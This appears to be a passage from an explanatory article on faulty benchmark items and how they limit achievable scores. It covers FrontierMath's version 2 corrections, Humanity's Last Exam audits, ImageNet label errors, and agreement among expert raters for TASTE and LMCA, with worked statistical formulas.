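Other faults came from how people assembled the benchmarks. Some MMLU questions had five options in the original exam, and whoever cut them to four removed the right one. A Thai exam question asked how many nouns a sentence contained. The answer was seven, but text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven on the scanned page as a three, so none of the options was correct.

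The method finds only some of the faults. Vendrow and colleagues had already marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid. Even if 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty, reading them would uncover fewer than half of those 88. The search also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed, even though people had checked it carefully.

If every model gets a question wrong, the scores for that question are all zero and can't be correlated with anything. When the key to a hard mathematics problem is a long number with one wrong digit, no model will match it, and the statistics can't show whether the problem is faulty or just too hard. The method also needs many different kinds of model. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

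Statistical screening can also flag a good question. If a benchmark tests two unrelated skills, a model may be strong in one and weak in the other, and a valid question can then correlate negatively with the rest. Experts therefore still have to read each flagged question.

To save the experts some of this work, Truong and colleagues also tried having a language model check the questions first. They gave OpenAI's o1 each of the first 100 GSM8K questions, along with its answer key and several models' answers, and asked whether the question was valid and, if not, what was wrong with it. When o1 called a question invalid, it was right 98% of the time. But o1 could easily solve these school problems, and a model that can't solve a problem is much less able to tell whether the key is wrong.

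### How FrontierMath came to need a second version

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems from over 60 mathematicians. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and checked that guesses would be right no more than 1% of the time. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this error rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks, and planned to reduce it with more reviews and rewards for reporting errors.

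By early 2026 FrontierMath had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in the harder Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grader, and fixing it gave GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 credit for correct answers that had been marked wrong. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The scored part of Tier 4 had only 48 problems, so each was worth 2.1 percentage points.

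Epoch AI also corrected the statement of one of its public sample problems at that time. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written, which differed from the answer in the key.

On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. People then reviewed the problems, and Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. The changes listed in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* affect 147 problems in total, or 42% of the original set.

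| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

By May, the review had flagged about a third of the 350 problems, or roughly 117. The final count of faulty problems was 147, so at least 30 or so had not been flagged by then. Most of the faulty problems could be repaired. Only 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1–3 had to be removed, compared with 7 of the 19 in Tier 4.

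Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the faults in FrontierMath problems "small but critical errors". A single wrong condition or calculation mistake can change the answer to an otherwise good problem. Such errors are hard to catch by reading, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, while the hardest take several days. A reviewer who follows the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently may well accept the same mistake. Epoch AI also keeps all but twelve of the problems private so that models can't learn the answers, which leaves few outsiders able to find mistakes in them.

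Epoch AI reports that all scores rose on version 2 and that the ranking of the models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The change also affected older models' scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in October 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 scored Tier 4 problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists a version 2 score of 20% for an OpenAI model released on 7 October 2025, almost certainly GPT-5 Pro. Tier 4 now has 41 problems, excluding the two public ones, so 20% means 8 solved. The seven-point increase therefore comes from two more solved problems, one of them probably the problem regraded in January, and from the shorter list.

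Stronger models probably gained more, because a model loses nothing from a faulty answer key if it couldn't have solved the problem anyway. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 51.7% for GPT-5.5 on Tiers 1–3 of the old version. Two months later, the same model scored about 75% on the new version of the harder Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The tiers differ and the test set-ups may too, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of the corrections. But a model would not normally do so much better on harder problems, and the old version's faults are a likely reason.

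Version 2 may contain new errors introduced by the corrections. A copy of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* from 17 November 2026 lists no further corrections. The best score on this tier is now 100%. The answers are very hard to guess, so if a model matches all of them, they are probably right, unless the model had seen them before.

A problem can have a correct answer key and still not test what its author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that the problem's author didn't know about the preprint. A reviewer who didn't know about it either would have found nothing wrong with the problem.

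### Estimating the faults nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many faults both of them missed. Suppose the first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15, or two-thirds. If the first reviewer also found two-thirds of all the faults, then 20 is two-thirds of the total, and there are 30. In general,

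estimated total = (faults found by the first × faults found by the second) / faults found by both

which here is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Between them the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about 5 remain unseen. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Its standard error is about 3.4 faults, so there could easily be as few as two unseen faults or as many as ten. Someone also has to confirm that the faults are real, because false alarms that only one reviewer raises would make the estimate too high.

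The formula assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a fault the first one found than any other fault. This assumption fails when both reviewers miss faults for the same reason. Suppose there are 20 more faults that neither reviewer has the knowledge to recognise. Their lists stay the same, so the formula still gives 30, but the true total is 50, with 25 unseen.

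The assumption can fail even when the reviewers work separately and each has some chance of finding every fault, because some faults are easier to see than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 obvious faults and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds 21 faults, 16.5 of which the other also finds. The formula gives a total of about 27, which would leave only one or two faults undiscovered. There are actually 50, and the reviewers together have missed about half of them.

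The formula can also give too high a total if one reviewer concentrates on wording and the other on calculations, because few faults will then appear on both lists. Underestimates are usually the greater concern, though, since reviewers of the same benchmark tend to have similar training and to notice the same obvious faults.

FrontierMath's history suggests how many subtle errors a benchmark can contain. The second reviews in 2024 found errors in about 5% of a random sample, while the 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the whole set. If the two sets of problems were equally faulty, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight of the faulty problems. This estimate is rough because the benchmark changed after 2024 and the two reviews may have had different standards for errors. Random sampling ensured that the second reviewers saw typical problems, but it could not make them better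 at finding the errors.

Adding a reviewer of a different kind, such as an AI model alongside a mathematician, makes it less likely that all the reviewers will miss the same faults. Designers can also measure how well reviewers perform by planting known faults among the questions and counting how many they find. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60%, and also report 30 real ones, the estimated total is 30 / 0.6 = 50 real faults, assuming they catch real faults at the same rate. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones, and designers will find it difficult to invent convincing examples of mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

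## Estimating the ceiling from the share of faulty questions

Once reviewers have estimated how many of a benchmark's items are faulty, a short formula turns that estimate into a ceiling. Let *e* be the share of items that are faulty, and let *g* be the share of those faulty items on which an ideal answerer still gets the mark. The ideal answerer gets every sound item right, so

ceiling = (1 − *e*) + *e* × *g*

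On the teacher's quiz, two of the ten keys are wrong, so *e* is 0.2 and *g* is 0, and the ceiling is again 80%. If an ideal answerer matched the key on half of the faulty questions, the ceiling would be 90%.

### How often a perfect answerer matches a faulty item

The value of *g* depends on what is wrong with the item.

| Fault | *g* | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 0 | The right answer never matches |
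| Two defensible answers, one of them in the key | About 0.5 | Nothing favours either answer |
| Unanswerable question with *k* options | 1/*k* | The answerer has to guess |
| Unanswerable question with an open answer | About 0 | A guess almost never matches |
| Lenient grader that also accepts wrong answers | 1 | The right answer still gets the mark |

These values are starting points. A physics question that doesn't mention air resistance may be unanswerable as written, but most physicists would assume they should ignore it, so *g* would be close to 1. A lenient grader doesn't change the ceiling but raises the chance level. If it accepts two of four options on an item, random guessing scores 50% on that item instead of 25%.

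*g* can be low even when nobody made a mistake in the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that, among the faults found by inspecting statistically suspicious items by hand, the most common came from rules that assign the key automatically. One such rule pairs a deliberately short response with a detailed one and marks the short one as better, even where the detailed one serves the user more. A perfect judge would pick the detailed response and be marked wrong. Other items had duplicate options or an answer that depends on a convention. For these, *g* is about 0.5 if there are two candidates.

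When a benchmark has several kinds of fault, each kind lowers the ceiling by its share of the items times (1 − *g*). Suppose 200 four-option items include 10 with wrong keys, 6 with two defensible answers and 4 that nobody can answer. An ideal answerer loses 10 marks on the first group, 3 on the second and 3 on the third, so the ceiling is 92%. If an audit reported only that 10% of the items were faulty, *g* would be unknown. Setting *g* to 0 gives 90%, the lowest possible ceiling at that error rate.

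### How precisely a sample fixes the ceiling

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 items picked at random from a large benchmark and finds that five are faulty. The best estimate of *e* is 5%, but another 100 items might have had two faulty ones or nine. The formula from earlier gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points and a 95% interval from 0.7% to 9.3%. With so few faulty items, this interval is too symmetrical, because the true rate could be further above 5% than below it.

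A better method is to find the error rates that could plausibly have produced five faults. A sample of 100 would contain five or more faults only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 1.6%, and five or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 11.3%. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%, so if *g* is 0, the ceiling is between 89% and 98%. A model that scored 92% might have reached the ceiling or might still be six points short of it.

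A benchmark may contain faulty items even if the reviewer finds none in a sample. If 3% of its items are faulty, a sample of 100 will contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time. To estimate an error rate near 5% to within two percentage points, the reviewer would need to check about 460 items.

The interval covers only the luck of the sample and assumes that the reviewer judges every item correctly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for people who sometimes misjudge whether a model's answer is right, and the same algebra works for people who look for faults. If reviewers flag a share *s* of the faulty items and wrongly flag a share *a* of the sound ones, the share they flag overall is

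*r* = *s* × *e* + *a* × (1 − *e*)

and solving for the true error rate gives

*e* = (*r* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose reviewers flag 5% of items and catch 60% of real faults. The true share of faulty items is 8.3% if they never flag a sound item, but 3.5% if they wrongly flag 3% of sound items. The correction can move the ceiling in either direction, and it needs separate estimates of the detection rate *s* and the false-alarm rate *a*, which can be obtained, for example, by planting known faults.

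### Sampling agreed and disputed items separately

Reviewers often know in advance which questions are more likely to be faulty. They can group the questions by that likelihood, estimate the share of faulty questions in each group, and average those shares, weighting each by the group's share of the benchmark. Statisticians call this a stratified estimate.

Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, did this for a test of whether a speaker on the phone has finished talking or has only paused. The test has 4,168 clips of Tamil speech, each eight seconds long, and a Google language model that accepts audio supplied the labels. One person listened to 197 clips without seeing any labels, and Santhoshkumar compared the two sets of verdicts. Two sources of evidence about the label agreed on 62.3% of the test set, where the labels were 99.3% accurate. On the disputed 37.7%, they were 93.5% accurate. The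 weighted average is

0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%

With only two possible labels, an ideal listener never matches a wrong one, so *g* is 0 and 97.1% is the ceiling.

These percentages are consistent with one wrong label among 135 agreed clips and four among 62 disputed ones. If those counts are right, disputed clips made up only 31% of the sample, so the unweighted accuracy of 97.5% would have been slightly too high. The standard error of the weighted figure is about 1.3 points, nearly all of it from the disputed clips. Listening to 125 disputed clips and 72 agreed ones would have reduced it to about 1.0 points with the same amount of work.

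The listener also made mistakes. All seven language models that Santhoshkumar tried as labellers contradicted three of the listener's 197 verdicts in the same direction, and on a second listen the models were right. Three corrections matter because the estimate rests on about five errors, and Santhoshkumar warns against treating 97.1% as a hard limit. But the best model in the study scored 86.1%, so it had room to improve under any reasonable estimate of the ceiling.

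An earlier set of labels would have given a far lower ceiling. Those labels came from a simple rule that marked a speaker as unfinished whenever a pause fell inside a transcript segment. The listener agreed with the "unfinished" labels only 44.4% of the time, because people often finish a sentence mid-segment and then start another.

### Five error rates for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how far careful reviewers can differ about one benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, built it from 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects. They describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Reviewers with graduate degrees read the questions before release, but the builders did not expect them to check every solution fully.

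In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that about 29% had faulty answers, meaning answers that peer-reviewed publications directly contradicted. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis.

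The builders responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Each question had several reviewers, and its author could reply. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as faulty. The builders estimate 15.4% for the whole benchmark, after two audits of 200 questions each in which students from leading American universities solved the questions in full.

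For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models then attempted each question eight times. Specialists at Alibaba made the final decision, passing 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain.

The other 73% of the benchmark is not all faulty, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring. Model scores can be used to estimate how many revisions matter. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text-only items whose question or answer changed, and 9.95 points on the full text-only set. The unchanged items should produce no gain on average, so the changed ones make up about 9.95 / 38.0, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the published results,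 and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share | Ceiling if *g* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Published evidence contradicts the answer | 29% | 71% |
| Builders, one dissenter enough | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% | 75% |
| Builders, full review | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree after the author's reply | 18% | 82% |
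| Builders, general audit | Samples of 200 from all subjects | Disagreement after discussion | 15.4% | 85% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | Question or answer needed a revision | About 26% | 74% |

Part of the spread comes from differences between subjects, since the builders found more disagreement in biology, chemistry and health than overall. Sampling error also contributes, because a rate of 15.4% in a random sample of 200 has a 95% margin of error of about five points.

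The estimates of 18% and 25% differ because of the rule for settling disagreements. If three reviewers each independently wrongly reject 5% of sound answers, at least one will object to about 14% of them. The builders give a good reason not to count every objection, which is that in several cases one reviewer knew of an important source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. But their procedure also considers the views of question authors, who may defend a wrong answer. The 18% could therefore be too low, and the 25% too high.

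Reviewers also disagree about how to interpret a question. One question in the benchmark is about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used as both draft and target. The original answer was less than 1, because hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer could reasonably defend the original answer, so this item seems more debatable than wrong.

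The ceilings in the table are probably too low for the error rates beside them, because *g* is unlikely to be exactly 0. One question that FutureHouse criticised is about what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating. The keyed answer is nectar, for which FutureHouse could find no good evidence. But the other options include three foods found only in New Zealand, where snakeflies don't live, and combinations containing one of those foods. An ideal answerer could rule these out, leaving only nectar and fungus. The builders say that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and on those questions a poorly supported key may not lower a good answerer's score.

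Model scores give a rough upper value for *g*. On the items whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues revised, seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the revision and between 43% and 52% after it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest ratio, since its 20% before the revision was 40% of its 50% after. If an ideal answerer had the same ratio, the ceiling would be 84% instead of 74%. This estimate is probably too high, because a model can also match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the question's author.

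If all 689 uncertain questions (28% of the benchmark) had wrong answer keys, the ceiling would fall from 74% to about 46%. That is very unlikely, because "uncertain" means only that the reviewers could not decide whether the answer was correct. In engineering and the humanities, which the repair stage did not cover, about three-quarters of the answers that reviewers did not pass were marked "uncertain". A specialist in the relevant field might find most of these answers correct.

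### Why difficult questions are more often faulty

The high rates of faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam may partly result from how the builders chose them. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if every model tested got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. They made more than 70,000 attempts, with a prize of up to $5,000 for a question, and about 13,000 questions passed. Models that answer correctly are marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so a question with a wrong key passes this screen easily, while one with a correct key has to be really difficult.

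Suppose 5% of drafts are faulty, and models fail 95% of the faulty drafts and 10% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 drafts, 50 are faulty and about 48 of those survive. Of the 950 sound drafts, 95 survive. A third of the kept questions are therefore faulty, and if *g* is 0, the ceiling has fallen from 95% to 67%. In general,

faulty share of kept items = *e* × *x* / (*e* × *x* + (1 − *e*) × *y*)

where *x* is the chance that a faulty draft survives and *y* the chance that a sound one does. Only the ratio of *x* to *y* matters. It grows as models improve, because better models fail fewer sound questions. With models that fail 90% of sound drafts, the screen barely changes the error rate, which rises to 5.3%. With models that fail only 2%, 71% of the kept questions are faulty.

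*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Two teams had independently relabelled its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could apply a screen and then count the wrong labels among the images that remained. Under the main relabelling, a label is wrong if human annotators did not mark the object it names in the picture.

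| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11% |
| One standard classifier gets them wrong | 24% | 28% |
| At least 40 of 66 classifiers get them wrong | 15% | 38% |
| At least 50 of 66 get them wrong | 11% | 42% |
| All 66 get them wrong | 4% | 61% |

The made-up figure of 95% for *x* is much too high for a strict screen. Only about 21% of the wrongly labelled images were missed by all 66 classifiers, because at least one classifier usually gave the same wrong label. But only 1.6% of the correctly labelled images were missed by all of them. The ratio is about 12.5, somewhat larger than the 9.5 in the example, and the initial error rate was also higher. Both increase the share of wrong labels among the surviving images. Only 11% of the survivors were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a benchmark designer would hope to find.

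In the other relabelling, 69% of these survivors and 16% of images overall have wrong labels. On 14% of images, the two teams disagree about whether the original label is right, so the exact rates depend on which team's judgment one accepts. Both teams, however, found a higher share of wrong labels among the survivors than overall.

Even when few of a benchmark's labels are wrong, errors can be common among the items that remain after screening. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, only 0.8% of the test labels are wrong, yet about half of the images that passed Guo's strictest screens had wrong labels. One screen kept 13 images, of which 7 were mislabelled. The effect also appeared in VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures. The official answer matched that of fewer than half of the ten annotators for 19% of all questions, but for 66% of the questions that all six of Guo's models failed.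 Such answers are disputed but not necessarily wrong.

Checking questions after the screen can remove many of the faulty ones. For ImageNet-A, people chose clear pictures of single objects from images that earlier classifiers had got wrong. One annotator, who could not see any model's answers, judged 10% of its labels to be wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-Hard, built with a different screen, has a larger share of faulty labels. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those that Guo could check have no correct label among the accepted answers, which puts the ceiling for that half at about 68%. For images from its other sources, the same annotator judged 41% of the labels to be wrong. The annotator had missed 4 of 14 known wrong labels and flagged no correct ones, so correcting for reviewer error raises the 41% to 57%. Because this correction relies on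 only 14 test cases, the interval runs from 40% to 90%.

### What the faults did to the ranking

Guo scored 103 classifiers on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, first with the original answers and then with only the objects that the annotators had found. Both scores exclude images that contained none of the 1,000 classes. The best classifier went from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. It gained marks on 26% of the images it had previously got wrong, but lost them on 13% of those it had got right, because the objects it had named were not in the images. So real classifiers can match wrong labels quite often, whereas an ideal answerer would not.

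The order of the classifiers also changed little. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.93. The 103 classifiers form 5,253 pairs, so a τ of 0.93 means that roughly 180 pairs, or 3.5%, swapped order. Classifiers in the top ten moved by at most two positions. A benchmark can therefore have a ceiling far below 100% and still rank models reasonably well, provided that the faults lower all their scores by about the same amount.

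Stricter screens gave less stable rankings. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. For 36 classifiers not used in the screen, τ between the ranking on these images and the ranking on all the surviving images was 0.85, and one classifier moved eight places. For the images that all 66 got wrong, τ was 0.72 and the largest move was 13 places, but only 41 of these images passed the check, so luck accounts for some of that movement.

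The 444 confirmed images were still difficult. The 36 classifiers averaged 44% on them, compared with 22% before the check and 79% on ImageNet as a whole. Designers can therefore use a screen to find hard items as long as they check the selected items afterwards.

Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, did this for 100 research-level mathematics questions. Faults are easy to miss in this subject, as the revision of 42% of FrontierMath showed. They accepted a question only if at most three of five models solved it. An AI-assisted review then raised 16 possible problems, which led to 12 revisions and three removals. After further rounds of testing, they sent the questions no model had solved back to the people who wrote them. Question writers corrected four more answers during these rounds, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

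## Estimating the ceiling from disagreement among experts

The answer keys for TASTE and LMCA consist of experts' judgments, so designers can't count the errors by proving answers wrong, as a mathematician could with a math answer key. They instead ask several experts to judge the same items and measure their *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often, or how closely, independent raters give the same judgment.

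The ceiling is usually higher than the rate at which two experts agree, because they can disagree when either of them is wrong, while an ideal judge loses marks only when the answer key is wrong. Estimating how much higher requires some assumptions about the experts' mistakes.

### How TASTE got its labels

Baig and colleagues recruited TASTE's ten researchers from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, an independent research centre. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of the ten read the three proposals for each research question. Each first scored the proposals alone and rated their confidence in the scores as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores.

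The two pairs did not talk to each other, so each could serve as a check on the other. Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question and counted how often the two people in the other pair shared it.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
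| Any | 53% | 49% |

The improvement that Baig and colleagues highlight, from 53% to 68%, combines the discussion with the confidence filter. Discussion alone took agreement from 53% to 49%, a drop small enough to be chance, and the filter alone raised it to 59%. Among confident researchers, agreement rose from 59% to 68% after discussion, but that rise is only about as large as its standard error because the two figures come from 70 and 58 comparisons. The data are fairly good evidence that confident judgments after discussion are better than a coin flip, but they don't show how much the discussion contributed.

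Requiring the researcher's two scores to differ by at least two points raised agreement again, from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons. To get more, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different research questions, since every proposal had an overall score on the same scale. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in such a pair, so they drew one score for each proposal at random from the two people who had not discussed it with the label's author, and checked which was higher. Agreement on these pairs was 64% without the two-point rule and 79% with it.

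The filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues dropped pairs until no proposal appeared more than ten times, which left the final 92. Seven of these were ties, which they excluded. On the other 85, the drawn scores favoured the same proposal as the label 77.4% of the time.

The 77% agreement figure is uncertain. If the 85 pairs were independent, its standard error would be 4.5 points and its 95% interval would run from about 69% to 86%. Some proposals are repeated, so the real interval is wider. The figure also depends on which pairs are dropped. When Baig and colleagues repeatedly made most of that choice at random, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%, with a median of 77%.

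Baig and colleagues also tried a more common method, which counts only the pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. This left 50 of the 92 pairs, with 83% agreement. Their 77% figure may be lower partly because people use the scale differently. If one researcher's 3 is another's 4, comparing a score from each adds noise unrelated to the proposals, and Baig and colleagues think the 77% is slightly too low for this reason. However, it may be too high because they justified their filters by the effect on agreement in the same data, so a new group of researchers might agree with the labels somewhat less often.

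The researchers who labeled the proposals in TASTE had 90 minutes alone with each batch of fifteen and 60 minutes to discuss it, or about ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the forum post in which Baig and colleagues announced TASTE objected that this was too little. More time would probably have removed some errors, since recordings of the discussions show that 17% of disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal. The ceiling of TASTE therefore applies to labels made at that speed, and slower work on the same proposals could raise it.

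### From an agreement rate to an ideal judge's score

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each pick it with probability *p*, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving for *p*, on the assumption that researchers do better than a coin flip, gives

*p* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

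Agreement of 77% between researchers implies that each one is right about 87% of the time. The labels come from one such researcher. An ideal judge, who always picks the better proposal, matches a label whenever the label is right and so scores about 87%, ten points above the agreement rate.

| Way of estimating agreement | Agreement | Ideal judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping pairs at random, lowest result | 70% | 82% |
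| Published estimate | 77% | 87% |
| Dropping pairs at random, highest result | 82% | 90% |
| One other researcher scored both proposals | 83% | 91% |

The calculation changes if the people who supplied the labels were more accurate than the people who checked them. Let the labels be right with probability *p* and the checkers with probability *q*. Then

agreement = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

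Agreement is 0.76 + 0.01, or 77%, whether the labels are 95% right and the checkers 80%, or the other way round. The ideal judge scores 95% in the first case but only 80% in the second, and we can't tell from the agreement rate which case we are in.

TASTE is probably closer to the case with better labels. Every label comes from someone who was strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points, while the checkers could have any level of confidence. That suggests a ceiling above 87%.

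Differences in difficulty, by contrast, lower the estimated ceiling. Suppose that 54% of the pairs are so clear that every researcher gets them right, and the other 46% are so close that everyone is guessing. Two researchers then agree on all the clear pairs and half of the close ones, or 77% in total. The labels are also right for 77% of the pairs, so the ideal judge scores 77%. When labellers and checkers are equally accurate, 87% is the highest ceiling consistent with 77% agreement, and it requires every pair to be equally hard. A realistic mix of easy and hard pairs would make the ceiling somewhat lower.

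In all these cases the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate, provided that the researchers' mistakes on any one pair are independent and that they do no worse than a coin flip on any pair. Under those conditions TASTE's ceiling could be anywhere from 77% to the high nineties. Fable 5's 60% is well below the bottom of that range, so the comparison with models doesn't depend on the exact ceiling.

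### Correlations between raters

LMCA's experts give ratings instead of choosing between two options, but similar reasoning applies. Treat each rating as the sum of what the argument deserves and an independent error. Let *V* be the variance of the deserved ratings and *E* the variance of the errors. The *reliability* of the ratings is the share of their variation that is signal and not noise:

*r* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

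If two raters make errors of the same typical size, the correlation between them equals *r*, because the deserved ratings are the only thing they have in common. An ideal judge gives exactly the deserved ratings. The correlation between those and one rater's marks is

*V* / √(*V* × (*V* + *E*)) = √*r*

If two raters correlate at 0.64, an ideal judge correlates with either of them at 0.80. The ideal judge's correlation is higher because only one rater's errors lower it, whereas both raters' errors lower the correlation between them.

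Averaging several raters reduces the errors further. With *k* equally good raters, the reliability of their average is given by the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The ideal judge's correlation with the average rating is the square root of that average's reliability. If raters correlate with each other at 0.64, the ideal judge's correlation rises from 0.80 with one rater to 0.88 with two and 0.94 with four. Designers can therefore raise a benchmark's ceiling by averaging more ratings of each item.

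An example from medicine shows how averaging ratings can raise the correlation between experts. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) describes a dataset in which physicians and medical coders rated how closely pairs of medical terms were related. The average correlation was 0.68 among the physicians and 0.78 among the coders, but the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.85, even though this comparison crosses two professions. All three figures come from 29 pairs of terms on which agreement was relatively high. In the original dataset, the correlation between participants was only 0.51, so a ceiling estimated from the smaller set does not apply to the larger one.

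### Where LMCA's 0.85 comes from

LMCA's raters use a detailed rubric that defines what each number means, which prevents some disagreement. Besides centrality, strength and correctness, they rate how clear a critique is, how much of it is padding and whether it sticks to one issue. For the overall mark, they start by multiplying strength by centrality, which gives roughly the share of the position that the critique refutes. They then adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A perfect refutation buried in confused and mistaken text might get 0.5 instead of 1.

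Multiplying strength by centrality also avoids a dispute that the raters could not settle. Suppose a critic says that approval voting fails an essential criterion, but the criterion is in fact unimportant. One rater may call this a weak attack on something central and another a strong attack on something peripheral, but the product is low either way. Cooper and colleagues found such cases so common that they stopped trying to resolve differences over strength and centrality separately.

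To measure agreement, four people rated 52 randomly chosen critiques of 19 positions. A fifth person rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. They rated separately, as is usual for LMCA, then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of something about the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

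Agreement on these 52 critiques may be higher than in the rest of the dataset, because people tend to take more care when they know that someone will check their work. Emery Cooper, the main rater, didn't know which critiques belonged to the test, but the other raters usually did.

In the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues expressed the result as a loss, the average absolute difference between two sets of marks, with half the weight on the overall mark. They treated the average of everyone's final ratings as an approximation of the truth and asked how closely a judge who gave exactly those ratings would match Cooper's own.

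| Judge | Compared with | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the final ratings | Cooper's first ratings | 0.126 |
| Average of the final ratings | Cooper's ratings after double-checking | 0.079 |
| GPT-5 | Cooper's first ratings | 0.206 |

Cooper cut the ideal judge's loss by more than a third by double-checking her ratings of the same questions. She could consult the best AI judges' ratings while she did this, but felt that they helped little and that most of the benefit came from looking again. The ceiling of a rated benchmark therefore depends partly on how carefully the raters worked.

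The two losses for the ideal judge may be too low. The average includes Cooper's own final ratings, which pull it towards her, and the long discussion may have led the panel to agree on some conclusions that happened to be argued well.

Epoch AI reports that LMCA's designers put the ceiling for its current score at a correlation of around 0.85, based on the arguments with four to six raters. In principle, 0.85 could be the correlation between two raters, in which case an ideal judge would reach √0.85, or about 0.92. If it is already the ideal judge's correlation, two raters correlate at 0.85², or about 0.72.

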